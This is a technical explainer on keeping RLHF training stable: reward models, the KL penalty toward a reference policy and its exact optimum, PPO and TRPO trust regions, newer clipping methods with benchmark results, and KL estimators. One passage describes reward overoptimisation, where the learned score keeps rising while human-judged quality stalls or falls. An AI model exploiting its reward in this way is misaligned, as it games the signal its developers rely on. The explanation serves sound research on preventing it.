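# Reference policies, KL penalties and trust regions: keeping reinforcement learning from human feedback stable

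## The training objective, the policies involved and what moves

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and people pick the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher. The method suits goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and most large developers have used it since.

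The learned score is a stand-in for human judgement, and it is most reliable on text similar to what people compared. During training, the model can start to produce text unlike those examples, so RLHF usually includes a constraint that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 in the usual three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, a group of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced the supervised model. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The third, reinforcement learning, used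 another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, so the score came from the reward model alone.

Reward models mostly rest on the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which makes the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depend on the difference of their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point gap gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

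### The objective and its solution

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For a fixed prompt, π(y) is the probability that the learner, the model under training, produces response y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference policy produces it. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the supervised model.

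The KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two are:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under π than under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. Practitioners call it "KL distance", although Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is not a true distance. The order of the policies matters. Because the average is over the learner's responses, the divergence grows large when the learner often writes things that are rare under the reference, but grows much less when the learner stops writing things that are common there.

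RLHF then maximises expected reward minus a charge for divergence:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π.

With a penalty coefficient of β, moving one nat further from the reference improves the objective only if it raises expected reward by more than β. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

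This objective has an exact solution. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a proof that takes a few lines. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put this expression for r into J, and the π_ref terms cancel:

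J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer. The proof requires β above zero, a reward with an upper bound, and a reference that gives every response some probability, which language models do by construction.

A small example shows how the formula behaves. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

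| | Reference | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.739 | 0.426 |
| Response B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.201 | 0.315 |
| Response C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.259 |
| Expected reward | 0.11 | | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| KL from the reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.12 | 0.92 |

At β = 1 the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.219, gives the column in the table. At β = 0.5 the multipliers are 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

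C has the highest reward but remains the least likely response in both columns. Always answering C would earn a reward of 2, but its divergence from the reference would be log 100, or 4.6 nats, giving a penalty of 2.3 at β = 0.5. The total of −0.3 is lower than the unchanged reference's 0.11. C dominates only when the penalty is weak, as at β = 0.1, where its probability is 0.9996. Its probability under the reference matters just as much. If C had started at one in a million, with A taking up the difference, its probability at β = 0.5 would be about 0.00003. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue from this mechanism that a good response can stay out of reach if the reference almost never produces it, even when its reward is high.

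Adding a constant to all rewards leaves the solution unchanged because the constant cancels in Z, so the reward model's arbitrary zero is harmless. Doubling all rewards has the same effect on the solution as halving β. A value such as β = 0.1 therefore means little without knowing the scale of the reward, and comparing β across papers that scale rewards differently is mostly pointless.

The formula gives the policy that maximizes the objective, but real training may stop well short of it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, checked this on a small model, using a sentiment classifier's output as a known reward. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After training on two million continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum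 at the same KL, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near a prior behaviour. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied the idea to sequence generators, with a conventionally trained network as the prior. Ziegler's team at OpenAI built on this work in 2019, using the penalty to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model against a reward model trained on human comparisons. Their reference was the language model before any human feedback. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used a supervised summarisation model as the reference. Raters preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written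 ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to general instructions in 2022, with the penalty at every token, and labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still lists the KL penalty toward a reference as the most common regulariser, used in most RLHF implementations, though Dymetman cites recent work on reasoning models that drops it.

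### Three policies, two constraints

The objective contains two policies, the learner and the reference. Training also involves a third, the sampling policy, which is the version of the model that wrote the responses being trained on. Each policy has a role in a round of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in all three OpenAI papers. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the steps of a round roughly as follows.

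1. Take a snapshot of the learner. This snapshot is the sampling policy. It writes a batch of responses, and the software stores the probability of every token.
2. Score each response with the reward model, and run it through the reference policy to get the reference's probability for every token. At each token, subtract β times the log of the sampling policy's probability over the reference's. These penalised rewards then stay fixed for the rest of the round.
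3. Update the learner several times on the same batch. After the first update the learner is no longer the policy that wrote the responses, so the algorithm weights each token by the probability ratio: the learner's probability divided by the sampling policy's. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has left a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2.
4. Discard the batch and start again.

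Both constraints use a ratio of probabilities, which is probably why people confuse them. The ratio in step 3 has the sampling policy in its denominator and belongs to the trust region, the neighbourhood of the current policy in which an update's estimate of improvement still holds. The ratio in step 2 has the reference policy in its denominator and belongs to the KL penalty. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) explains that the reference keeps the model near its starting point, while the sampling policy supplies the batch and the baseline for the local ratio.

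The two constraints also work on different timescales. Ziegler and colleagues trained their summarisation policy on two million responses in batches of 512, with four updates per batch. The learner was therefore never more than four updates ahead of its sampling policy, but it ended the run more than 15,000 updates away from the reference.

Neither constraint can replace the other. Many small steps, each acceptable under the clipping rule, can together move the policy far from where it started, and Rane and colleagues stress that clipping puts no hard bound on cumulative drift. Clipping does not strictly bound a single step either. A penalty that the algorithm computes in step 2 and then holds fixed cannot prevent an oversized update in step 3.

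The terminology is inconsistent. In classical PPO, as Cha and Cho note, the "reference" is the previous iterate, whereas RLHF almost always anchors to the initial supervised model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL term as a trust-region penalty, even though it measures distance from the supervised model and not from the last update. In some methods, two of the policies are the same. *APO* (2025) uses the previous iteration's sampling policy as the reference, so the anchor moves during training and no longer holds the learner to the original model.

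A separate reference policy needs no gradient updates, but *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that it must still process every response in full, which takes a lot of compute at scale.

### What moves during training

The optimum π* depends on the reward r, the reference π_ref and the coefficient β. If all three stayed fixed and the reward were accurate everywhere, RLHF would only have to move the learner toward a fixed target. Most of the difficulties arise because at least one of the three changes or because the reward is inaccurate in places.

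The mix of training responses changes because each batch comes from a newer sampling policy. Only responses that this policy writes receive a score. This does not change π*, but it determines which parts of π* the learner can find. The human comparisons usually cover responses from earlier models. For InstructGPT, most covered responses from supervised models, and only some covered responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

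That lag makes the reward model less accurate even when the model itself does not change. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this as a distribution shift. The reward model that best predicts choices among the supervised model's responses is generally not the one that best predicts choices among the current learner's. The two typically coincide only at the first update, and collecting more comparisons of the old responses does not remove the mismatch. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems safe in practice. If it could, unlimited data would solve the problem. The mismatch shows up as reward overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality as judged by people stalls or falls.

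Developers can respond by retraining the reward model, which changes r and therefore π*. Ziegler and colleagues trained theirs once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during it, on fresh comparisons of the learner's output. On two summarisation tasks, raters preferred the resulting policy about two thirds of the time over one whose reward model was trained on the same number of labels, all for the original model's output. On simpler style tasks there was no real difference. They also warned that training runs varied a lot and that they could not repeat many of them with human raters, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They found continuous label collection awkward to run and debug, and recommended alternating large batches of labelling with training instead, as Stiennon and colleagues later did.

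Repeating the cycle involves further choices, which *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes. The new reward model can be trained on only the latest comparisons or on old and new ones together. The policy can be trained against the last reward model or a combination of several, and it can restart from the supervised model or continue from where it was. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates two policy updates with one reward-model update, building the new comparisons from responses generated before and after the policy changed. Training the reward model on those comparisons alone made it slightly worse, which the paper tentatively attributes to forgetting. The method therefore mixes in data from the reward model's original distribution.

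Some methods don't give each response a fixed score. In Nash learning from human feedback, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) reviews, a preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. Such a model can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a single score cannot. Training becomes a game in which a policy is trained to win comparisons against an opponent policy, and a KL penalty toward the reference, applied to both players, gives the game a unique equilibrium. The self-play algorithm in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) draws both responses from the current policy, so the opponent changes at every update. A response that used to win most of its comparisons can then start to lose them even though the preference model hasn't changed.

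The reference can also change. Lambert notes that it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Some methods replace it at intervals during a run or make it a running average of the learner. Each of these updates also changes π*, so the optimum comes to depend on the learner's own earlier policies.

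## Trust regions: limiting the change in one update

PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates because generating text is slow. But the batch records how well each token worked when the sampling policy wrote the rest of the response. After some updates, the policy being trained may continue the response differently.

A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a model can put one caveat in the opening sentence of its answer and another in the closing sentence. The reward is 1 for exactly one caveat, 0 for two and −1 for none. The sampling policy includes each caveat half the time, independently of the other, so its expected reward is 0.25. Responses with an opening caveat average 0.5 and those without one average 0, and the same holds for the closing caveat, so both seem worth encouraging. If the learner makes both certain, the gain estimated from the old samples is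 0.5, but every response now has two caveats and the expected reward drops to 0. A smaller update that raises both probabilities to 0.6 has an estimated gain of 0.10 and an actual gain of 0.07.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for the gap. Write V for expected reward, μ for the sampling policy and w for the probability ratio at one token. The prediction from old samples, known as the surrogate, is

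L(π) = E[r(y) · Σ (wₜ − 1)], where y comes from μ and the sum runs over its tokens.

The actual change, V(π) − V(μ), equals L(π) minus an error term made up of products of changes at different positions. L measures each token's change as if the rest of the response still came from the sampling policy. In the caveat example, the error is 0.03 for the small step and 0.75 for the large one.

### The improvement bound

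If the two policies are close, the error is small. The usual measure of closeness here is total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or simply the share of the probability that has moved. Let D be the largest TV between μ and π in any context. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the paper that introduced the algorithm TRPO, proved a bound for reinforcement learning in general. In TV form it reads

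V(π) − V(μ) ≥ L(π) − [2ξγ/(1−γ)²] · D².

γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, L is the discounted version of the surrogate, and ξ is the largest advantage in absolute value. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average in the same situation. When γ is 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 19,800 times ξ.

Both sides are zero when π = μ. Near that point, the surrogate gain grows in proportion to the step size and the penalty grows with its square, so a small enough step in a direction that increases the surrogate also increases the expected reward. Repeatedly maximising the right-hand side gives a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls.

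Language-model training normally has no discounting, and with γ = 1 the formula divides by zero. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for responses of at most T tokens, in which ξ is the largest reward in absolute value:

V(π) − V(μ) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T−1) · D².

We can treat the caveat example as a two-step response. For the small update, D is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.04 and the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.06. The actual gain was 0.07. For the large update, D is 0.5, so the penalty is 1 and the formula does not guarantee any gain.

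The penalty is much larger for long responses. At 1,000 tokens and ξ = 1, the factor in front of D² is about two million. If D is 0.001, the penalty is 2, which is more than the full range of a reward between 0 and 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 would require D to stay below about 0.00007. Because D is a maximum over contexts, a single context where the next-token distribution shifts sharply sets the penalty for the whole response. Rescaling the reward makes no difference, because it changes ξ and L by the same factor.

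*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds that grow with T^1.5 and with T instead of T². They still depend on the largest divergence at any token, which no rule that treats tokens separately can control, so the method drops whole responses that break the limit. Qi and colleagues' second bound instead replaces the penalty with 4ξ times the TV summed along a response and averaged over responses, which they describe as tighter for long responses. However, the surrogate gain can never exceed 2ξ times that same sum, so the right-hand side is never above zero, and the bound limits how much an update can lose but cannot guarantee that it gains anything. For responses of realistic length, the bounds seem more useful for designing updates than for certifying any particular one.

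### TRPO's constrained step and PPO's clipping

TRPO turns the bound into a procedure.

1. Sample a batch from the current policy and estimate the advantage of each action.
2. Form the surrogate, the average of ratio times advantage over the batch.
3. Find the parameters that maximise the surrogate while the average KL divergence between the sampling policy and the new policy stays below a threshold δ.
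4. Use the new policy to sample the next batch.

Step 3 departs from the theory in three ways. First, it uses a hard limit instead of a penalty, to allow larger updates. Second, it uses KL divergence instead of TV, which is valid because TV² is at most half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds with KL taken in either direction. Third, it limits the average divergence instead of the maximum, which weakens the guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves only that such a step can reduce performance by at most an amount that depends on δ.

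The bigger obstacle is cost. Solving step 3 requires second-order information about how the divergence curves as the parameters change, and this is impractical for large models. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaced the constrained problem with an objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle. For each token, PPO maximises

min( w·A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A ),

where A is the advantage and clip replaces any ratio outside the band with the nearest edge. The first term is the surrogate. The second is the same quantity with the ratio held inside the band, and taking the smaller of the two gives a pessimistic estimate. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses the same expression but gets A by comparing each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. It therefore needs no separate model to estimate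 advantages.

With ε = 0.2, four cases arise outside the band.

| Advantage | Ratio | w·A | Clipped term | Smaller term | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Blocked |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Passes |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Blocked |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Passes |

When the clipped term is smaller, it is a constant, so its gradient is zero and the token has no effect on the update. This happens only if the update would push the token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. Clipping does not affect updates that would bring the probability back, or any updates while the probability is inside the band.

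Clipping does not keep the ratio inside the band. A blocked token stops contributing to the gradient, but nothing pulls its ratio back, and updates for other tokens change the same weights and can push it further out. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, notes that the clipped objective is flat beyond the edge of the band, so parameters far outside the trust region can score as well as parameters on its boundary. Clipping defines no formal trust region, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), although it has convergence guarantees of another kind.

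### What the ratio misses

Clipping is also poorly suited to a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, because it limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, not the amount of probability that moves. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage that rises from a probability of 0.001 to 0.003 has a ratio of 3, so clipping blocks any further increase, though only 0.002 of the probability has moved. A token with a negative advantage that falls from 0.90 to 0.75 has a ratio of 0.83, so clipping doesn't limit the update, though 0.15 of the probability has moved, 75 times as much.

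The average of |w − 1| over tokens from the sampling policy is exactly twice the TV. PPO in effect estimates the TV from a single token, and the estimate is very noisy when that token is rare. Together, rare tokens are common enough to matter. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tokens with a probability of 0.01 or less made up 7.8% of those sampled from an open-weight Qwen3 model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters.

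Clipping slows learning for rare tokens. If a token with probability 0.001 could grow only by a factor of 1.2 per batch, it would need about 25 batches to reach 0.1. Clip-Higher, a popular fix from the GRPO variant DAPO, raises the upper edge to 1.28. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why widening a fixed band can't solve the problem. With an upper edge of 1.2, a token at 0.08 can gain 0.016. To let it gain 0.4, the edge would have to rise to about 6, which would leave a token at 0.8 with no upper limit.

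Qi and colleagues tested the effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by removing the band for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned much faster than with GRPO and Clip-Higher. Removing only the upper edge sped up learning only a little. Removing only the lower edge made learning fast at first, but performance later dropped as the policy's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices) collapsed. Removing both worked best, which weakens the case for the idea behind Clip-Higher that the upper edge is the main problem.

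### Limiting the probability that moves

Several methods from 2026 replace the ratio with a measure of how far the distribution has shifted. Like PPO, Divergence PPO, from Qi and colleagues, blocks an update only when the token's probability is already moving in the direction of the update, but it also requires the divergence between the two next-token distributions to exceed a threshold δ.

Computing that divergence over the full vocabulary takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues use two approximations. The binary version treats the vocabulary as two items, the sampled token and everything else. Its TV is the change in the sampled token's probability, |π − μ|, which can be computed from the two probabilities PPO already has. The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled token separately, and groups the rest. Both can understate the true divergence because they miss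 shifts in probability among the grouped tokens. The two versions performed about equally.

BandPO keeps clipping but calculates a separate band for each token. Among all distributions within a distance δ of the sampling policy's, it finds the highest and lowest probability the token could have. Li and colleagues prove that in these extreme cases the probabilities of all other tokens shrink or grow by the same factor, so the search over the whole vocabulary reduces to an equation in one unknown. For a token with probability p, TV gives a band of 1 ± δ/p, the same limit as binary Divergence PPO. Their preferred version uses KL and has no closed-form solution, so a numerical solver finds the edges, which takes some extra computation.

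Other methods replace the cutoff with a smooth penalty. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced this approach with a quadratic penalty on w − 1. The penalty shrinks a token's gradient as its ratio nears the edge of PPO's band and reverses the gradient beyond the edge, which pushes the ratio back. DRPO, by Yao and colleagues, applies the same idea to the probability shift. It multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ when the update moves away from the sampling policy, and by 1 + |π − μ|/δ when it moves back.

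The table shows these rules applied to the two tokens. A weight of 1 applies the update at full strength, 0 blocks it, and a negative weight reverses it.

| Rule | Weight, 0.001 to 0.003 | Weight, 0.90 to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping, 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Binary Divergence PPO, TV, δ = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| BandPO, KL, δ = 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple Policy Optimization, ε = 0.2 | −9 | 0.17 |
| DRPO, δ = 0.1 | 0.98 | −0.5 |

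Simple Policy Optimization shows that smoothness alone doesn't help. When the formula uses a probability ratio, a rare token gets a huge correction even if its probability shifts by only 0.002.

### Results on mathematics, code and preference data

Most tests of these methods use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking a final answer or running code. Learning rates in this work are tiny, so training may not need a trust region. To test this, Qi and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Two methods without a trust region collapsed, while Divergence PPO came close to a perfect score.

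To find which updates caused the instability, they took one of the unstable methods and blocked only updates that would further lower the probability of a sampled token when that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, but raising the threshold to 0.8 did not. The blocked updates were at most 0.5% of the total. These updates are extreme versions of the 0.90-to-0.75 case, so the result is fairly direct evidence that clipping is too loose on likely tokens.

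Stability can also depend on which probabilities the divergence is measured from. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Many open-source implementations recompute the sampling probabilities with the training software. When Qi and colleagues measured divergence from these recomputed values, an otherwise stable version of their method collapsed.

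In larger experiments, Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters were trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems in five configurations. Divergence PPO learned faster than GRPO with Clip-Higher and reached higher final scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest for school students. In two RLHF experiments with a learned reward model, on Gemma-2-9B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reward also rose faster and further than with GRPO. That result is harder to interpret, because a learned reward can rise while quality falls. The Qwen3 model's win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the answers, offers some reassurance that quality did not fall.

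Li and colleagues compared BandPO with GRPO on four models. The figures are average percentage accuracy on AMC 2023 (another US contest) and the two AIME sets, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with Clip-Higher | BandPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 17.6 | 20.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.0 | 48.4 | 51.4 |
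| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 |

BandPO gains 2 to 4 points over plain GRPO, but only about 1 point over Clip-Higher on two of the models. The gain also depends on δ: on the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO scored slightly below Clip-Higher when δ was 0.03 or 0.10 instead of 0.05. The evidence from training is more convincing. BandPO clipped about as many tokens as GRPO but almost never clipped increases in the probability of rare tokens, and its entropy ended at 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO. When Li and colleagues loosened BandPO's tight limits on likely tokens to match Clip-Higher, accuracy fell on all four models.

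Yao and colleagues report that DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six of their settings, including two with low-precision arithmetic in which methods based on ratios often collapsed. Four of them also wrote the Divergence PPO paper, so this isn't an independent check. Their results also qualify the claim that a trust region is essential. Plain gradient ascent on the surrogate, with no limit on the change, sometimes did very well, and sometimes outperformed clipping. In three of the six settings, though, its accuracy fell during training, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17.

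Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), a separate group, made the broadest comparison. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with every combination of four divergences and three ways of estimating them. On mathematics, GRPO averaged 27.7%, DAPO's wider band 34.6%, and Divergence PPO 39.0%. The best combination reached 41.5%, using KL with each token's contribution weighted by its probability under the sampling policy. On code, the range was much narrower, from 52.4% for GRPO to 59.7% for the same combination, and DAPO (54.3%) did slightly better than Divergence PPO (53.8%). The table doesn't include variation across training runs, so small differences may be noise.

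### The case for plain clipping

Most of these comparisons run clipping at its default settings, which leaves open how well it would do with proper tuning. In the Cai grid, just raising the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to about 1.25 closed about 60% of the gap between GRPO and Divergence PPO on mathematics.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best available answer in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*. Their method limits w − 1 − log w, a common estimate of the KL divergence from a single token. This estimate depends only on the ratio w, so limiting it amounts to clipping with an asymmetric band, from 0.671 to 1.422 at their setting. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, their method averaged 23.4%, against 19.8% for symmetric clipping with ε = 0.2. But symmetric clipping reached 22.6% with the best of the several values of ε they tried. Over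 three runs each, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 0.6, so the remaining gap could easily be chance. A band derived from the full KL divergence, the more principled choice, scored 19.1%.

The tuned figure slightly overstates how well clipping performs, because ε was chosen by searching over results, and it comes from one small model. Still, it suggests that the newer methods' advantage comes partly from the weakness of the default. Binary Divergence PPO takes as little compute as clipping, so compute is now little reason to prefer either. The evidence on unstable training, especially with large models, favours a limit on probability. For a small, stable run, tuning ε first seems reasonable.

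### When clipping alone fails

Clipping can be combined with a KL penalty toward the sampling policy. This penalty, with strength λ, limits the change in one round of updates, whereas the usual KL penalty limits drift from a reference model. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) includes an experiment in which the penalty toward the sampling policy mattered a lot. A two-layer transformer was trained from scratch to write out a transformed copy of a binary sequence, with a reward only if the whole output was correct. There was no earlier model to serve as a reference, so Kaddour's version of GRPO used clipping and a penalty toward the sampling policy with λ = 0.04.

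With the penalty, the model trained with GRPO got 14.5% of sequences wrong at length 7 and 50.4% at length 10. Without it, the error was 66.6% at length 7 and 92.5% at length 8, and the model learned nothing useful on longer sequences. Error rose during training even though clipping was still on.

The likely explanation involves groups in which all eight attempts fail. Their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and they give no direction for learning. But once other groups have changed the shared weights, the penalty on these failed groups pulls the policy back toward the one that generated the batch. In a related setting with 32 attempts per prompt, Kaddour removed all groups with equal rewards, and GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. Reusing each batch also seems to contribute to the problem. A method with neither clipping nor a penalty ended at 2.0% error with one pass over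 each batch and 48.3% with four.

Clipping without a KL penalty does not always lead to this collapse. PPO with clipping and no KL penalty had 12.0% error at length 7, slightly better than GRPO with the penalty, and failed only from length 9. Cai and colleagues also trained their 8-billion-parameter model without a KL penalty, and even plain GRPO raised its mathematics score from 8.2% to 27.7%. That model could already solve some of the problems before training, whereas Kaddour's began with almost no successes to learn from.

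## Computing the KL penalty and its gradient

The KL penalty is an average over every response the learner could write, and there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token responses has 5,001 digits. Training software therefore uses the responses in the batch to estimate the divergence. Each response's log ratio is easy to compute because it is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

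Using a KL estimate to update the weights is harder than computing it, because an estimator that is correct on average can still move the weights in the wrong direction. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers, including the published pseudocode for GRPO.

### Three estimators

The usual estimators come from a blog post by an author of TRPO and PPO, Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response or token y sampled from the learner, let u = π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

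k1 = −log u

k2 = (log u)²/2

k3 = u − 1 − log u.

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly right. But single values are often negative, which a KL divergence never is, and averages over a few samples are noisy. k2 is never negative, but its average only approximates the KL. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. The average of u under the learner is the sum of π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y), which is 1, so the extra term averages to zero. It offsets some of the noise in k1 and keeps every value at or above zero.

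Here are the three estimators for the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where the learner has reached the optimum for β = 0.5.

| | Learner | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.426 | 0.90 | −0.75 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Response B | 0.315 | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Response C | 0.259 | 0.01 | 3.25 | 5.29 | 2.29 |
| Average | | | 0.92 | 1.73 | 0.92 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.62 | 2.11 | 0.81 |

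The true KL is 0.92, so k2 is nearly twice the true value. It is much more accurate when the policies are close. Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions and found that k2 was off by only 0.2% at a KL of 0.005, but 25% too high at a KL of 0.5. At a KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3.

k3 looks best in all these cases, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees it a lower variance than k1. Suppose the learner samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives 0.3. Then k1 is −5.7 and k3 is 293. Such tokens are rare, but one of them can dominate the estimate for a batch.

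### Why an unbiased value can have the wrong gradient

All of this concerns measuring the KL. To penalise it, training needs its gradient, and the weights affect the average of an estimator k in two ways. They change the value of k for a given response, and they change how often the learner writes that response. The gradient therefore has two parts:

∇E[k(y)] = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) · ∇log π(y)].

Adding the KL estimate to the loss, as GRPO does, produces only the first part of the gradient, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as PPO does in RLHF, produces only the second part, because the reward is already fixed when the update begins.

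For k1, the first part is the average of ∇log π(y). This equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because the sum is always 1. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, however large β is. Putting k1 in the reward gives the right gradient, because the part it leaves out is zero. Putting k2 in the loss also gives the right gradient, even though its value is wrong, because ∇k2 = k1 · ∇log π(y).

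k3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref‖π), with the two policies swapped. Most papers call this the forward KL and the usual penalty the reverse KL, though Tang and Munos use "reverse" for the swapped one. k3 in the reward gives the correct gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss restores the correct total.

The next table gives the penalty's expected gradient for each response's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Training moves against this gradient, so a negative entry means the penalty makes the response more likely.

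| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (k1 in reward, k2 in loss) | −0.71 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in loss | −0.47 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| k3 in reward | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.36 |

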